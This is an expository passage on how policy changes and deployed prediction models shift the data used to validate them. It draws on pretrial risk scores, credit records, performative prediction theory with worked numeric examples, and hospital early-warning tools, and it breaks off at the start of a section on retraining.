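| Risk category | Original estimate | Denver 2013 | Denver 2014 | Mesa 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
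| 3 | 23% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| 4 | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

The overestimate in category 4 is too large for reminders alone to explain. Even reminders as effective as Nebraska's postcards would have reduced 49% only to about 32%. Denver's scores were also unusually high before the reform. In 2012, 49% of its defendants were in the top two categories, compared with 31% in the development data.

One possible reason is how the tool scores missing answers. It treats most of them like unfavourable ones, so a defendant with no recorded answers about a phone or housing gets 18 points, enough to move from category 1 to category 2. If Denver's staff left more answers blank than the developers had, the higher categories would include more people who were not especially likely to miss a hearing.

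The definition of a missed hearing also matters. Terranova and Ward tested the tool on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016 in seven counties. Based on the original estimates for these defendants' categories, 24% would be expected to miss a hearing. 30% missed at least one, but only 20% did so and received a formal sanction such as an arrest warrant. The tool therefore underestimated the risk if all missed hearings count, and overestimated it if only those that led to a sanction do. NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, argues that the usual label, "failure to appear", is too broad and makes defendants seem riskier than they are.

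Koepke and Robinson say in their March 2018 draft that old data "will lead to" overestimates, but on the website of their organisation, Upturn, they say that old data "may cause" them. The Colorado figures support the more cautious wording better.

### More hearings in New Mexico

Bernalillo County, New Mexico, has used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for felony cases since June 2017. The PSA, developed from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, rates a defendant's risk of missing court from 1 to 6. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 cases from July 2017 to June 2023. The share of defendants who missed a hearing rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 29.7% during it and 33.5% afterwards.

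In March 2022, the state's Supreme Court made status hearings mandatory for defendants who were not in jail. Severson and Ferguson counted 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. They think the new requirement, rather than defendants becoming less reliable, is probably the main reason for the increase in missed hearings, since each additional hearing is another chance to miss one.

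If a defendant misses each hearing with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing at least one of *n* hearings is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 7%, this is 20% for three hearings and 30% for five. The additional hearings could therefore have produced an increase of this size even if no defendant became less reliable.

However, the study's "during" period began two years before the order, so comparing cases before and after March 2022 would be a better test. The 33.5% figure covers only cases that opened after May 5, 2023 and closed by the end of June, and those cases are unlikely to be typical.

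The order may also raise defendants' future scores. Under the PSA's scoring rules, one missed hearing in the past two years adds two of a possible seven points (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026, *Evidence to Move Forward*). Someone who misses a new status hearing could therefore look riskier at the next arrest than an identical person would have before 2022.

A change in the criminal law could have a similar effect on the PSA's other outcomes. About 19% of the Bernalillo defendants faced a new charge before their case ended, and for a quarter of those people the most serious new charge was a drug offence. If New Mexico had legalised drugs, that share could have fallen to about 14% even if everyone had behaved the same way.

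### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument behind these cases in 1976. Governments were using past statistical relations, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas pointed out that these relations resulted from decisions people had made under the old policies. People may decide differently under a new policy, so the old relations may not hold. Similarly, a score based on data from courts that sent no reminders estimates how often people miss hearings when nobody reminds them.

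Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that a policy change does not affect, such as people's preferences. In the calculation above, the 7% chance of missing any one hearing stays the same when the court adds hearings. A model that predicted attendance at single hearings would remain accurate, but one that predicted whether a defendant ever misses a hearing would become inaccurate. Reminders would make both models inaccurate. Lucas warned that a relation may change, but his critique can't be used to estimate how much.

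### Can the ranking survive?

Defenders of these scores can accept all of this and reply that judges mainly need a ranking. If the true rates for two groups fall from 40% and 10% to 30% and 8%, the score still ranks the group with the higher rate first, and a court can correct the percentages using recent cases. The results for the PSA support this reply. The table shows the share of defendants at each score who missed a hearing. The first two columns are from Koepke and Robinson, and the third is calculated from Severson and Ferguson's counts.

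| PSA score | Development data | Later validation | Bernalillo County, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 23% | 30% |
| 5 | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| 6 | 40% | 30% | 45% |

In every column, people with higher scores missed more hearings. People with the highest score missed hearings less often than the development data implied in one validation and more often in the other, so these data do not show a consistent overestimate. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, also found more missed hearings at higher risk levels in 10,872 felony cases from two other New Mexico districts, where 10% of the lowest-risk defendants and 51.5% of the highest-risk ones missed court. They recommend that the state keep using the PSA.

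The ranking in Bernalillo also seems to have stayed about as accurate over time. The AUC for missed hearings was 0.64 in a 2021 study of cases from before the pandemic and 0.66 in the 2024 study. But the two samples overlap, which would make any change look smaller.

Colorado's tool offers weaker support. Its categories stayed in the right order in Denver and Mesa, but in Mesa the rates ranged only from 7% to 15%. In the 2015–2016 cases, the tool's AUC for missed hearings was 0.54 in one of Terranova and Ward's analyses and 0.59 in another, not far above chance. Attributing this to the reform would require the AUC for cases from before 2013.

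A reform can also make a score's ranking wrong if it helps some people more than others. Suppose 40% of one group miss hearings, mostly because they forget, and 25% of another group miss them deliberately. If reminders halve the first group's rate and have no effect on the second's, the second group, which the score rates as safer, is now riskier, with 25% missing hearings compared with 20% of the first. This is concept shift, so reweighting old cases would not correct it.

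A tool can still rank people correctly when its categories no longer justify the consequences courts attach to them. If a court requires close supervision for category 4, and the share of people in that category who miss hearings falls from 49% to 20%, the court imposes the same restrictions on people who pose less than half the risk. Validations often address only the ranking. Lovins and Magnuson, for example, limited their study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, to the tool itself and left "how policies changed behavior after release" to other analyses.

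### Missed payments that disappeared from credit files

Credit scores use people's repayment records to predict whether they will repay in future. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes how US policy changed these records. The government paused payments on federal student loans from early 2020 to September 2023. For the next year, borrowers had to pay again, but missed payments did not appear in their credit files. The recorded delinquency rate on student loans fell below 1% during the pause, then jumped to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025, when missed payments started to appear again. More than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and more than a million of them lost at least 150.

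During the pause, no payment was due, so borrowers with the same features really were less likely to fall behind. This is concept shift. Credit files looked much the same in the following year, but some borrowers did miss payments then, and only the recording had changed.

If a lender in those years validated its score against serious delinquency on any debt, it counted people who had stopped paying their federal student loans as good borrowers, as long as they paid everything else. When the score had rated such a person as risky, the lender recorded a false positive. The few student-loan delinquencies still in the files presumably came mostly from private loans, so lenders could learn little from them about federal borrowers.

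In early 2025, the error went the other way. Of the 5.6 million borrowers newly recorded as delinquent, 3.2 million had previously scored below 620. A lender that treated everyone below 620 as risky would have had a sensitivity of 57% for this group. But some of the other 2.4 million had probably been missing payments for months, and their scores didn't reflect this because the files left out the missed payments. The apparent surge was also largely a return to normal. In the first quarter of 2025, 13.7% of student-loan borrowers were at least 90 days late or in default, compared with 14.4% five years earlier.

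A credit-card company would probably validate its scores on card payments, which these rules did not hide. It would still need to know whether customers whose scores suddenly dropped had become less likely to pay their card bills. According to the New York Fed, the flow of student debt into serious delinquency rose from 0.70% in the last quarter of 2024 to 16.19% a year later, while the figure for credit cards barely changed, from 7.18% to 7.13%. This suggests that the student-loan trouble did not spread widely to credit cards, but the card figure also includes everyone without a student loan. The company could compare the card payments of customers whose scores fell because of student loans with those of customers whose scores were equally low for other reasons.

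The flow had slowed to 7.72% by the third quarter of 2026, although 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late (Farrington, 2026, *New York Fed*). A lender that validated its score on 2025 alone would therefore be relying on another unusual year.

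## How deploying a model changes the data it is judged on

A lender's score can also change how people repay. If a bank charges more interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, their payments become harder to meet and more of them default. Lucas's critique therefore applies to predictive models as well as to government policies, because adopting a model is a change of policy. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. An evaluator who compares results from before and after the adoption of a model that makes such predictions is comparing two populations that differ partly because of the model.

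### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, he meant a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Other forecasts make themselves false. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and traffic builds up.

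Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, he argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it predicted.

In 1954, Herbert Simon gave a partial answer, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. A prediction can affect the outcome only if it is public, because people can then act on it. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and R(*p*) is the outcome when a forecaster publishes the prediction *p*. The prediction comes true if R(*p*) = *p*. If R is continuous, at least one such prediction exists. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the graph of R must meet the diagonal, where outcome and prediction are equal.

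Simon applied this to elections. For example, a candidate might get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but lose 0.4 points for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some voters rally to the underdog. If a pollster publishes 55%, she will get 53%, so the pollster would have to publish 53.6% to be right. If voters prefer to back a winner, and she gains 0.4 points per point instead of losing them, the correct public forecast is 58.3%.

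To find these figures, the pollster has to know how voters respond. If the response is more complicated, a correct forecast may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction in markets under uncertainty may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

### A population that depends on the model

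*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Its models make a separate prediction for each person, and the predictions may change people's features as well as their outcomes. The central concept is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ, so that predictions have no effect on the population.

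The performative risk, PR(θ), is a model's average loss, or penalty for inaccurate predictions, on the population that results from deploying it. The decoupled risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the average loss of model θ on the population that results from deploying another model, θ′. Evaluators measure decoupled risk when they test a new model on old records, and performative risk once the model is in use. The two risks can differ even if both measurements are perfect.

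Take a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. Those with *x* = 1 have a warning sign in their records and those with *x* = −1 do not. Whether a borrower defaults is like the toss of a biased coin, and before the bank uses any model, the chance of default is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second. The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θ*x*. The bank sets interest rates accordingly, so that a high prediction makes default more likely and a low one makes it less likely:

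P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + 0.1*x* + 0.3θ*x*

These figures are invented, and the default rates are far higher than a real bank would accept. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of default is 1/2 + *ax*, the average loss is (1/4 − *a*²) + (*a* − θ)². The first term measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and the second measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

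On the old records, *a* is 0.1, so the best model has θ = 0.1. When the bank deploys it, *a* rises to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. The table shows what happens to this model and to two others discussed below.

| Model and data | Predicted default rate, *x* = 1 | Actual default rate, *x* = 1 | Loss from unpredictable outcomes | Loss from wrong probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1, old records | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
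| θ = 0.1, deployed | 60% | 63% | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| θ = 0.143, deployed | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| θ = 0.25, old records | 75% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.0225 | 0.2625 |
| θ = 0.25, deployed | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The first model's loss falls from 0.240 to 0.234 once it is in use, even though the model is unchanged and its probabilities, which were exactly right, are now wrong by three percentage points. The loss falls because the borrowers have become more predictable. If the bank flags everyone with a warning sign as a future defaulter, the sensitivity, specificity and precision of its flags all rise from 60% to 63%, while the base rate stays at 50%. An evaluator who saw only these figures would conclude that the classifier had improved.

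Deployment can also make a model look worse. Suppose the bank responds to high predictions with advice and easier terms, so that the last term in the formula is −0.3θ*x*. The same model's loss then rises from 0.240 to 0.246 and its precision falls to 57%, because the bank used its predictions to prevent defaults. This situation is common in hospitals.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into the model's loss on the existing population and the change in loss caused by deploying it. They call the two mechanisms learning and steering. For the first model in the table, the loss on the existing population is 0.240, and steering lowers the loss by 0.006.

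### Retraining until the predictions come true

When the bank notices that 63% of the first group default, it will probably retrain the model on the new data. The new model predicts 63%, which pushes the actual rate up to 63.9%. The next one predicts 63.9%, and the rate rises to 64.2%. Repeated retraining approaches θ = 0.1/0.7 = 0.143, where both the prediction and the actual rate are 64.3%. This model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would have a lower loss on the population that results from deploying this one.

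Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < μ/β. Here ε bounds how much the population's data distribution shifts when the model changes, μ is the strong convexity of the loss function, and β bounds how quickly the loss function's gradient changes.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the population changes in response to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount moves the population by at most ε times that amount. In the theorem, this movement is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, which is the minimum total of probability times distance moved needed to turn one into the other. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity constant, μ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the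 parameters vary. If μ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, and a small change in the data cannot move the best model far.

Changing the parameters by one unit moves the population by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, and so moves the best-fitting parameters by at most εβ/μ. If this ratio is below 1, each adjustment is smaller than the last, and after *k* rounds of retraining the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/μ)<sup>*k*</sup> times its starting value. For the bank, ε is 0.3 and both β and μ are 2, so every round removes 70% of the remaining distance.

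Retraining can fail when the population responds more strongly. Suppose the last term in the bank's formula is −1.2θ*x*. The first model predicts a 60% default rate for the first group, but 48% default. The bank retrains, and the new model predicts 48%, but 62.4% default. The next model predicts 62.4%, but 45.1% default. Each update overshoots, so the errors grow. An evaluator might well blame the training method when the cause is the borrowers' response.

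The theorem's assumptions can also fail when a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a fixed threshold, which is how most classifiers flag cases. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities are below a threshold. A tiny change in a prediction can then decide whether a student gets help, so the outcome may jump instead of changing smoothly.

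### Stable models and optimal models

An evaluator can check whether a deployed model is stable by retraining only on data collected under that model and seeing whether the new model does better on such data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from deploying a stable model never contradict it. A better model may still exist, but deploying it would have to produce a different population.

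The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. For the bank, PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.25. This model exaggerates the difference between the two groups, and deploying it widens that difference. Its loss is 0.225 after deployment but 0.2625 on the old records, which is worse than the 0.25 the bank would get by predicting 50% for everyone. The bank would have rejected this model if it had tested it before deployment.

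Tests after deployment would also make the optimal model look worse than another model. On the population that results from the optimal model, a model with θ = 0.175 has a loss of only 0.219. But if the bank switched to that model, the population would change again and the loss would be 0.227. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that verifying a model is optimal means comparing it with every other possible model, each on the population that would result from deploying it.

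The optimal model is not obviously desirable. This bank gets its more accurate predictions by making 67.5% of the first group default instead of 60%. This counts as an improvement in the theory because the loss depends only on accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with market power, since a large platform can push its users towards behaviour that suits it.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe two attitudes to such effects. Some people see them as a possible way to do good, while others want modellers to anticipate and counteract them. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither attitude satisfactory because the first may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility and the second may give up real benefits.

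### When the population also changes for outside reasons

So far, only the model has changed the population. Lee and Zrnic's partially performative model adds an outside influence, so that the population at time *t* is

D<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) = (1 − α<sub>*t*</sub>)D(θ) + α<sub>*t*</sub>P<sub>*t*</sub>

Here P<sub>*t*</sub> is a population that may drift over time but that the model does not affect, and α<sub>*t*</sub> is its share of the whole. If α is 0, only deploying a different model can change the population. If α is 1, the model has no effect on it, and Lee and Zrnic's formula describes an ordinary exogenous shift. 1 − α is therefore the share of the population that could have responded to the model.

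Suppose the bank deploys its first model and the loss falls from 0.240 to 0.237. The table gives three explanations. In all three, people with the warning sign start with a 60% default rate in both parts of the population.

| Share unaffected by the model (α) | Default rate in the affected part, *x* = 1 | Default rate in the unaffected part, *x* = 1 | Overall default rate, *x* = 1 | Average loss |
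|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 60% | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| 1 | – | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 0.237 |

In the first row, half of the borrowers respond to the model and nothing else has changed. In the second, nobody responds, and the entire improvement comes from an outside change. In the third, most borrowers respond, but an outside change has offset more than a third of the effect. The table assumes a mirror-image change among people without the warning sign. Even with its full records, the bank could not tell these cases apart, because the overall default rates are the same in all three. It would need to know which borrowers belonged to the unaffected part.

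Waiting for more data does not solve the problem. Each month adds one more loss figure, but also a new P<sub>*t*</sub> and perhaps a new α<sub>*t*</sub>, so there are always more unknowns than figures. If the bank could be sure that nothing outside had changed, it could deploy a second model and measure how far the default rates moved. This would show only the combined strength of the response, because the rates would move equally far whether half the borrowers responded with a strength of 0.3 or all of them responded with a strength of 0.15.

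Lee and Zrnic focus mainly on retraining, which the unaffected part can help by dampening the response. The condition for convergence relaxes to ε < μ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest unaffected share over the whole period. The bank's retraining, which overshot with a response of −1.2, would converge if half of its borrowers did not respond. But when P<sub>*t*</sub> drifts, the stable model also moves, and retraining has to follow it. The extra loss grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

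An experiment tested this theory with credit data on 30,000 people, using simulated borrowers who changed their features to get better scores. When the outside part was fixed, retraining did best if that part was large. When it changed at random in every round, retraining did best if its share shrank quickly. Because the borrowers' responses were simulated, the experiment illustrates the theory but cannot show how large α is in a real credit market.

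The formula also simplifies the effects of outside events. A recession would affect both borrowers who respond to their interest rates and those who do not, and it might change how strongly the first group responds. Lee and Zrnic suggest extending their approach beyond simple mixtures.

### Valid forecasts that predict badly

In the bank example, predictions affect whether people default but not whether they have the warning sign. Researchers call this outcome performativity. It is typical of medicine and education, where a prediction draws on someone's history and can influence only what happens next.

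Perdomo asks whether forecasts can be valid under these conditions, where valid means passing a set of tests. Each test multiplies the difference between outcome and forecast, *y* − *p*, by a function *c*(*x*, *p*) and checks that the average is close to zero. If *c* is always 1, the average forecast only has to match the average outcome, which is all that Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, required. If *c* is 1 for women with a forecast of 30% and 0 for everyone else, about 30% of those women must have the outcome. Passing a large collection of such tests is called multicalibration, which is much more demanding than ordinary calibration.

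Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that pass, even without knowing how people respond to them and even if the response is not continuous. The method uses algorithms that make one forecast at a time and correct for past errors. One of them, K29, works roughly as follows. For each new case, it looks up the errors of earlier forecasts, giving more weight to similar cases and similar probabilities. If forecasts near 1 have been too low, it predicts 1. Otherwise, if forecasts near 0 have been too high, it predicts 0. If neither is true, the weighted errors cancel out at some probability in between, and it predicts that probability.

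Such algorithms keep the average error small even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, so they also keep it small when a population responds to forecasts. After *n* cases, the forecaster has *n* slightly different prediction rules and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it halves when the number of cases quadruples.

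This largely answers Morgenstern's objection, but Perdomo also shows that valid forecasts can be uninformative. In his example, an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 50%, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher, so no fixed forecast can be right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average, and the errors will cancel out in any test that treats almost identical forecasts alike. Yet these forecasts are useless for predicting when the event will happen, and their average squared loss is about 0.25. If the forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01.

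The valid forecasts in this example therefore have the highest loss of any forecasts. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, forecasts that pass the appropriate tests are performatively stable. An evaluator could check whether the probabilities match the outcomes and whether another model would have done better on the same data, and find nothing wrong.

The example is extreme and does not show how often valid forecasts are this bad. In the bank example, the stable model is perfectly calibrated, and its loss is only about 2% higher than the lowest possible. Calibration is also useful to anyone who has to act on a probability. But it is weak evidence that a model is good, because a model can be calibrated whether the pattern it predicts already existed or the model helped create it.

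A low loss may not be the aim. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate in order to help them. If every student with a high predicted risk failed to graduate, the predictions would be accurate but the help would have been useless. A district could instead choose a loss that rewards graduation, as Perdomo suggests for cases where the goal is to change outcomes.

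### Trial groups that respond differently

Organisations often try out a model on a few people first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse what an organisation can learn from such a trial when both the trial group and the wider population respond to the predictions. For example, a navigation company might test a model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. They find that the worst case is when the trial group's response makes the predictions come true but the wider population's response makes them false.

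Suppose, in the bank's formula, that borrowers in the trial respond with a strength of +0.3 and the bank retrains until it reaches the stable model. The model's predictions for the trial group are then exactly right, with a loss of 0.230. But if everyone else responds with a strength of −0.3, the model will predict that 64.3% of those with the warning sign default, when only 55.7% do. Its loss on this group will be 0.254, worse than predicting 50% for everyone. More data from the trial would not have revealed the problem.

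A trial group's response could differ from that of the whole population. For example, a few hundred drivers can all take a quiet road without causing a traffic jam, but the road would jam if every driver in the city took it.

Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on how much worse a model can perform in the population than in the trial. The limits depend on the size of the trial group and on the share of its members whose data changed because of the predictions. The researchers illustrate the limits with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a hypothetical job agency that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Sending more people to training increases the possible gap, so the agency learns less reliably about the population. The limits cover the worst case, and the real gap could be much smaller. To calculate them, the agency would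 also have to know whose outcomes the training had changed, which is harder to observe than a driver's change of route.

### An unknown map without a memory

The main criticism of the theory is that D(θ) is usually unknown. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. Before deployment, the bank has only its old records. Afterwards, it has data on the population that results from the model it deployed, but not on the populations that other models would have produced.

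A limit on the sensitivity can be useful even when the map is unknown. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that evaluate a new model on the existing data and then allow for the largest shift that ε permits. For the bank's first model, moving one unit of probability from default to repayment changes the loss by at most 0.2. If the bank knows that ε is at most 0.3, changing θ from 0 to 0.1 can shift the population by at most 0.03, and that shift can change the average loss by at most 0.006. The loss after deployment must therefore be between 0.234 and 0.246, which are the losses in the self-fulfilling and self-negating versions of the example. But the bank would need evidence for the limit of 0.3, which its old records don't provide.

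Another approach is to deploy several slightly different models and compare the results. Li and colleagues give the example of a company charging slightly different prices across local markets. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that uses two models at once, each on half the population, so that outside changes affect both halves alike. Such comparisons can show how the population responds to small changes in the model, provided the groups do not influence each other. Li and colleagues' method requires a separate variant for each parameter, which may be practical for a policy with a few parameters, such as a tax rate or a credit cut-off, but not for a model with millions.

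Writing the population as D(θ) also assumes that it depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones, and that it responds fully as soon as the bank deploys that model. Later versions of the theory, including the one Rodemann and colleagues use, let the new population depend on the previous population as well as on the current model.

This matters for the timing of an evaluation. Suppose borrowers adjust slowly, so that each month their default rates move halfway towards the level the deployed model will eventually produce. The first model's loss then falls from 0.240 to 0.237 after one month, 0.2355 after two and 0.2348 after three, on its way to 0.234. The loss after one month matches the figure in the table of three explanations above, so a slow response by the whole population is a fourth possible explanation. If the model were withdrawn, half of its effect on default rates would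 remain a month later, and an evaluator who used that month as a baseline would underestimate the effect.

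## When acting on a prediction alters or hides the outcome

Hospitals use early-warning tools to prevent the events the tools predict. Suppose such a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients. With the ward's usual care, 50 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The table compares this with two other situations. In one, the staff give flagged patients an extra treatment that prevents half of the events. In the other, the staff decide that flagged patients are beyond help and withhold some of their usual care, and 70 of them deteriorate.

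| | Usual care | Extra treatment for flagged patients | Care withheld from flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 50 of 68 (74%) | 25 of 43 (58%) | 70 of 88 (80%) |
| Specificity | 882 of 932 (95%) | 882 of 957 (92%) | 882 of 912 (97%) |

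The tool flags the same 100 patients in every column. By all three measures, it looks worse when it helps the staff save 25 patients and better when its use harms 20. This is outcome performativity, as with the bank's interest rates.

A decision can also hide an outcome. If a bank refuses someone a loan, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid it. The refusal leaves no outcome to record, whereas treating a patient still produces one, though it reflects the treatment as well as the patient.

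### Tools that look worse because they work

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect of successful treatment on a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, the simulation added one with a certain probability. If that patient had deteriorated, the added intervention prevented the deterioration with a second probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than guessing, although the model had not changed. The interventions had prevented so many deteriorations among patients with high scores that most of the remaining ones were among patients with low scores.

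No hospital acts on every alert or prevents every event, so the real effect must be smaller. A randomised trial gives some idea of its possible size. According to the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, preliminary results suggest that CONCERN, an early-warning system that draws on nurses' records, reduced mortality by 35.6%. Suppose the system flags 80 of every 100 patients who would die without it, and all the prevented deaths are among those 80. Then 44 of the 64 patients who still die were flagged, and the measured sensitivity is 69% instead of 80%.

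When a tool's performance does decline in use, the cause is often unclear. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery. Its AUC fell modestly when researchers tested it in live use. Clinicians had acted on some of its predictions, which could account for part of the decline. But the original data included outpatients, while the new test was on inpatients, who probably resemble one another more. That similarity would also lower the AUC.

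An evaluator who knew how many events a tool had prevented could correct for them. Ansari and colleagues derive the formula

precision without the tool's effect = observed precision − CE / share of patients flagged

where CE is the change in the overall event rate that the tool causes. In the example, extra treatment lowers the event rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, so CE is −2.5 percentage points. The tool flags a tenth of patients, so the corrected precision is 25% + 25% = 50%.

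A real hospital would not know the 6.8%, so it would have to estimate how much the treatment helps and how many more patients receive it because of the tool. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which can make a treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital thought treatment lowered flagged patients' risk by 15 points instead of 25, it would estimate the precision at 40%.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is 98% in every column of the table. Ansari and colleagues show that it stays the same as long as the tool affects care only through its alerts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, expect it to look too high in their example, a hospital readmission model that shows doctors each patient's predicted risk. Doctors might then also arrange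 follow-up for patients just below the threshold, and fewer unflagged patients would be readmitted.

The choice of outcome also affects how much treatment distorts the figures. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to confirm quickly, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. But if prompt treatment did save lives, an evaluator who checked the alerts against deaths would count the patients it saved as false alarms. Checking whether patients had sepsis at the time of the alert would avoid this error.

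### Harmful models that keep their accuracy

Withholding care because of a prediction is an established practice. In small cell lung cancer, one purpose of prognostic scores is to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that would probably be futile (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*).

In a hypothetical example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves the therapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer on average. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit from it.

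Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When the centre adopts the model, 20 more people die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. In some of the researchers' simulations, the AUC of a harmful model rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

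A rise in the AUC can also be good news. If the centre had previously treated nobody, and the patients with a good outlook benefited from radiotherapy, the model would widen the gap by helping them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore combine the change in AUC with what the hospital did before:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
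| Everyone | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because care changes for only one of two groups. If the two groups' outcomes move apart, either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other has got worse, and the old policy shows which group's care changed. This reasoning requires that the model has a single yes-or-no feature, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that nothing else affects the outcomes. A new drug or a pandemic could therefore make the table misleading.

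Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the same simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not affected outcomes. Either patients receive the same treatment as before, or the changes in treatment make no difference. In the hospital example, a predicted risk of 50% is correct for flagged patients under usual care. If it is still correct after a year of extra treatment, the treatment has probably achieved nothing. However, it could also have helped some flagged patients and harmed others, or its benefit could have been offset because flagged patients became sicker for other reasons.

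They conclude that hospitals should judge such models mainly by what happens to patients, whereas monitoring guidance from the US and European drug regulators focuses on predictive performance. Ansari and colleagues object that outcomes are a poor guide to a model's accuracy, since patients may fail to improve because doctors ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer. Both points are sound, since a hospital may need to know whether a tool's predictions are right and whether using it helps.

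### Retraining on outcomes the tool has changed

So far, only the performance figures have been misleading. If developers retrain a model on the altered outcomes, the model itself can get worse.

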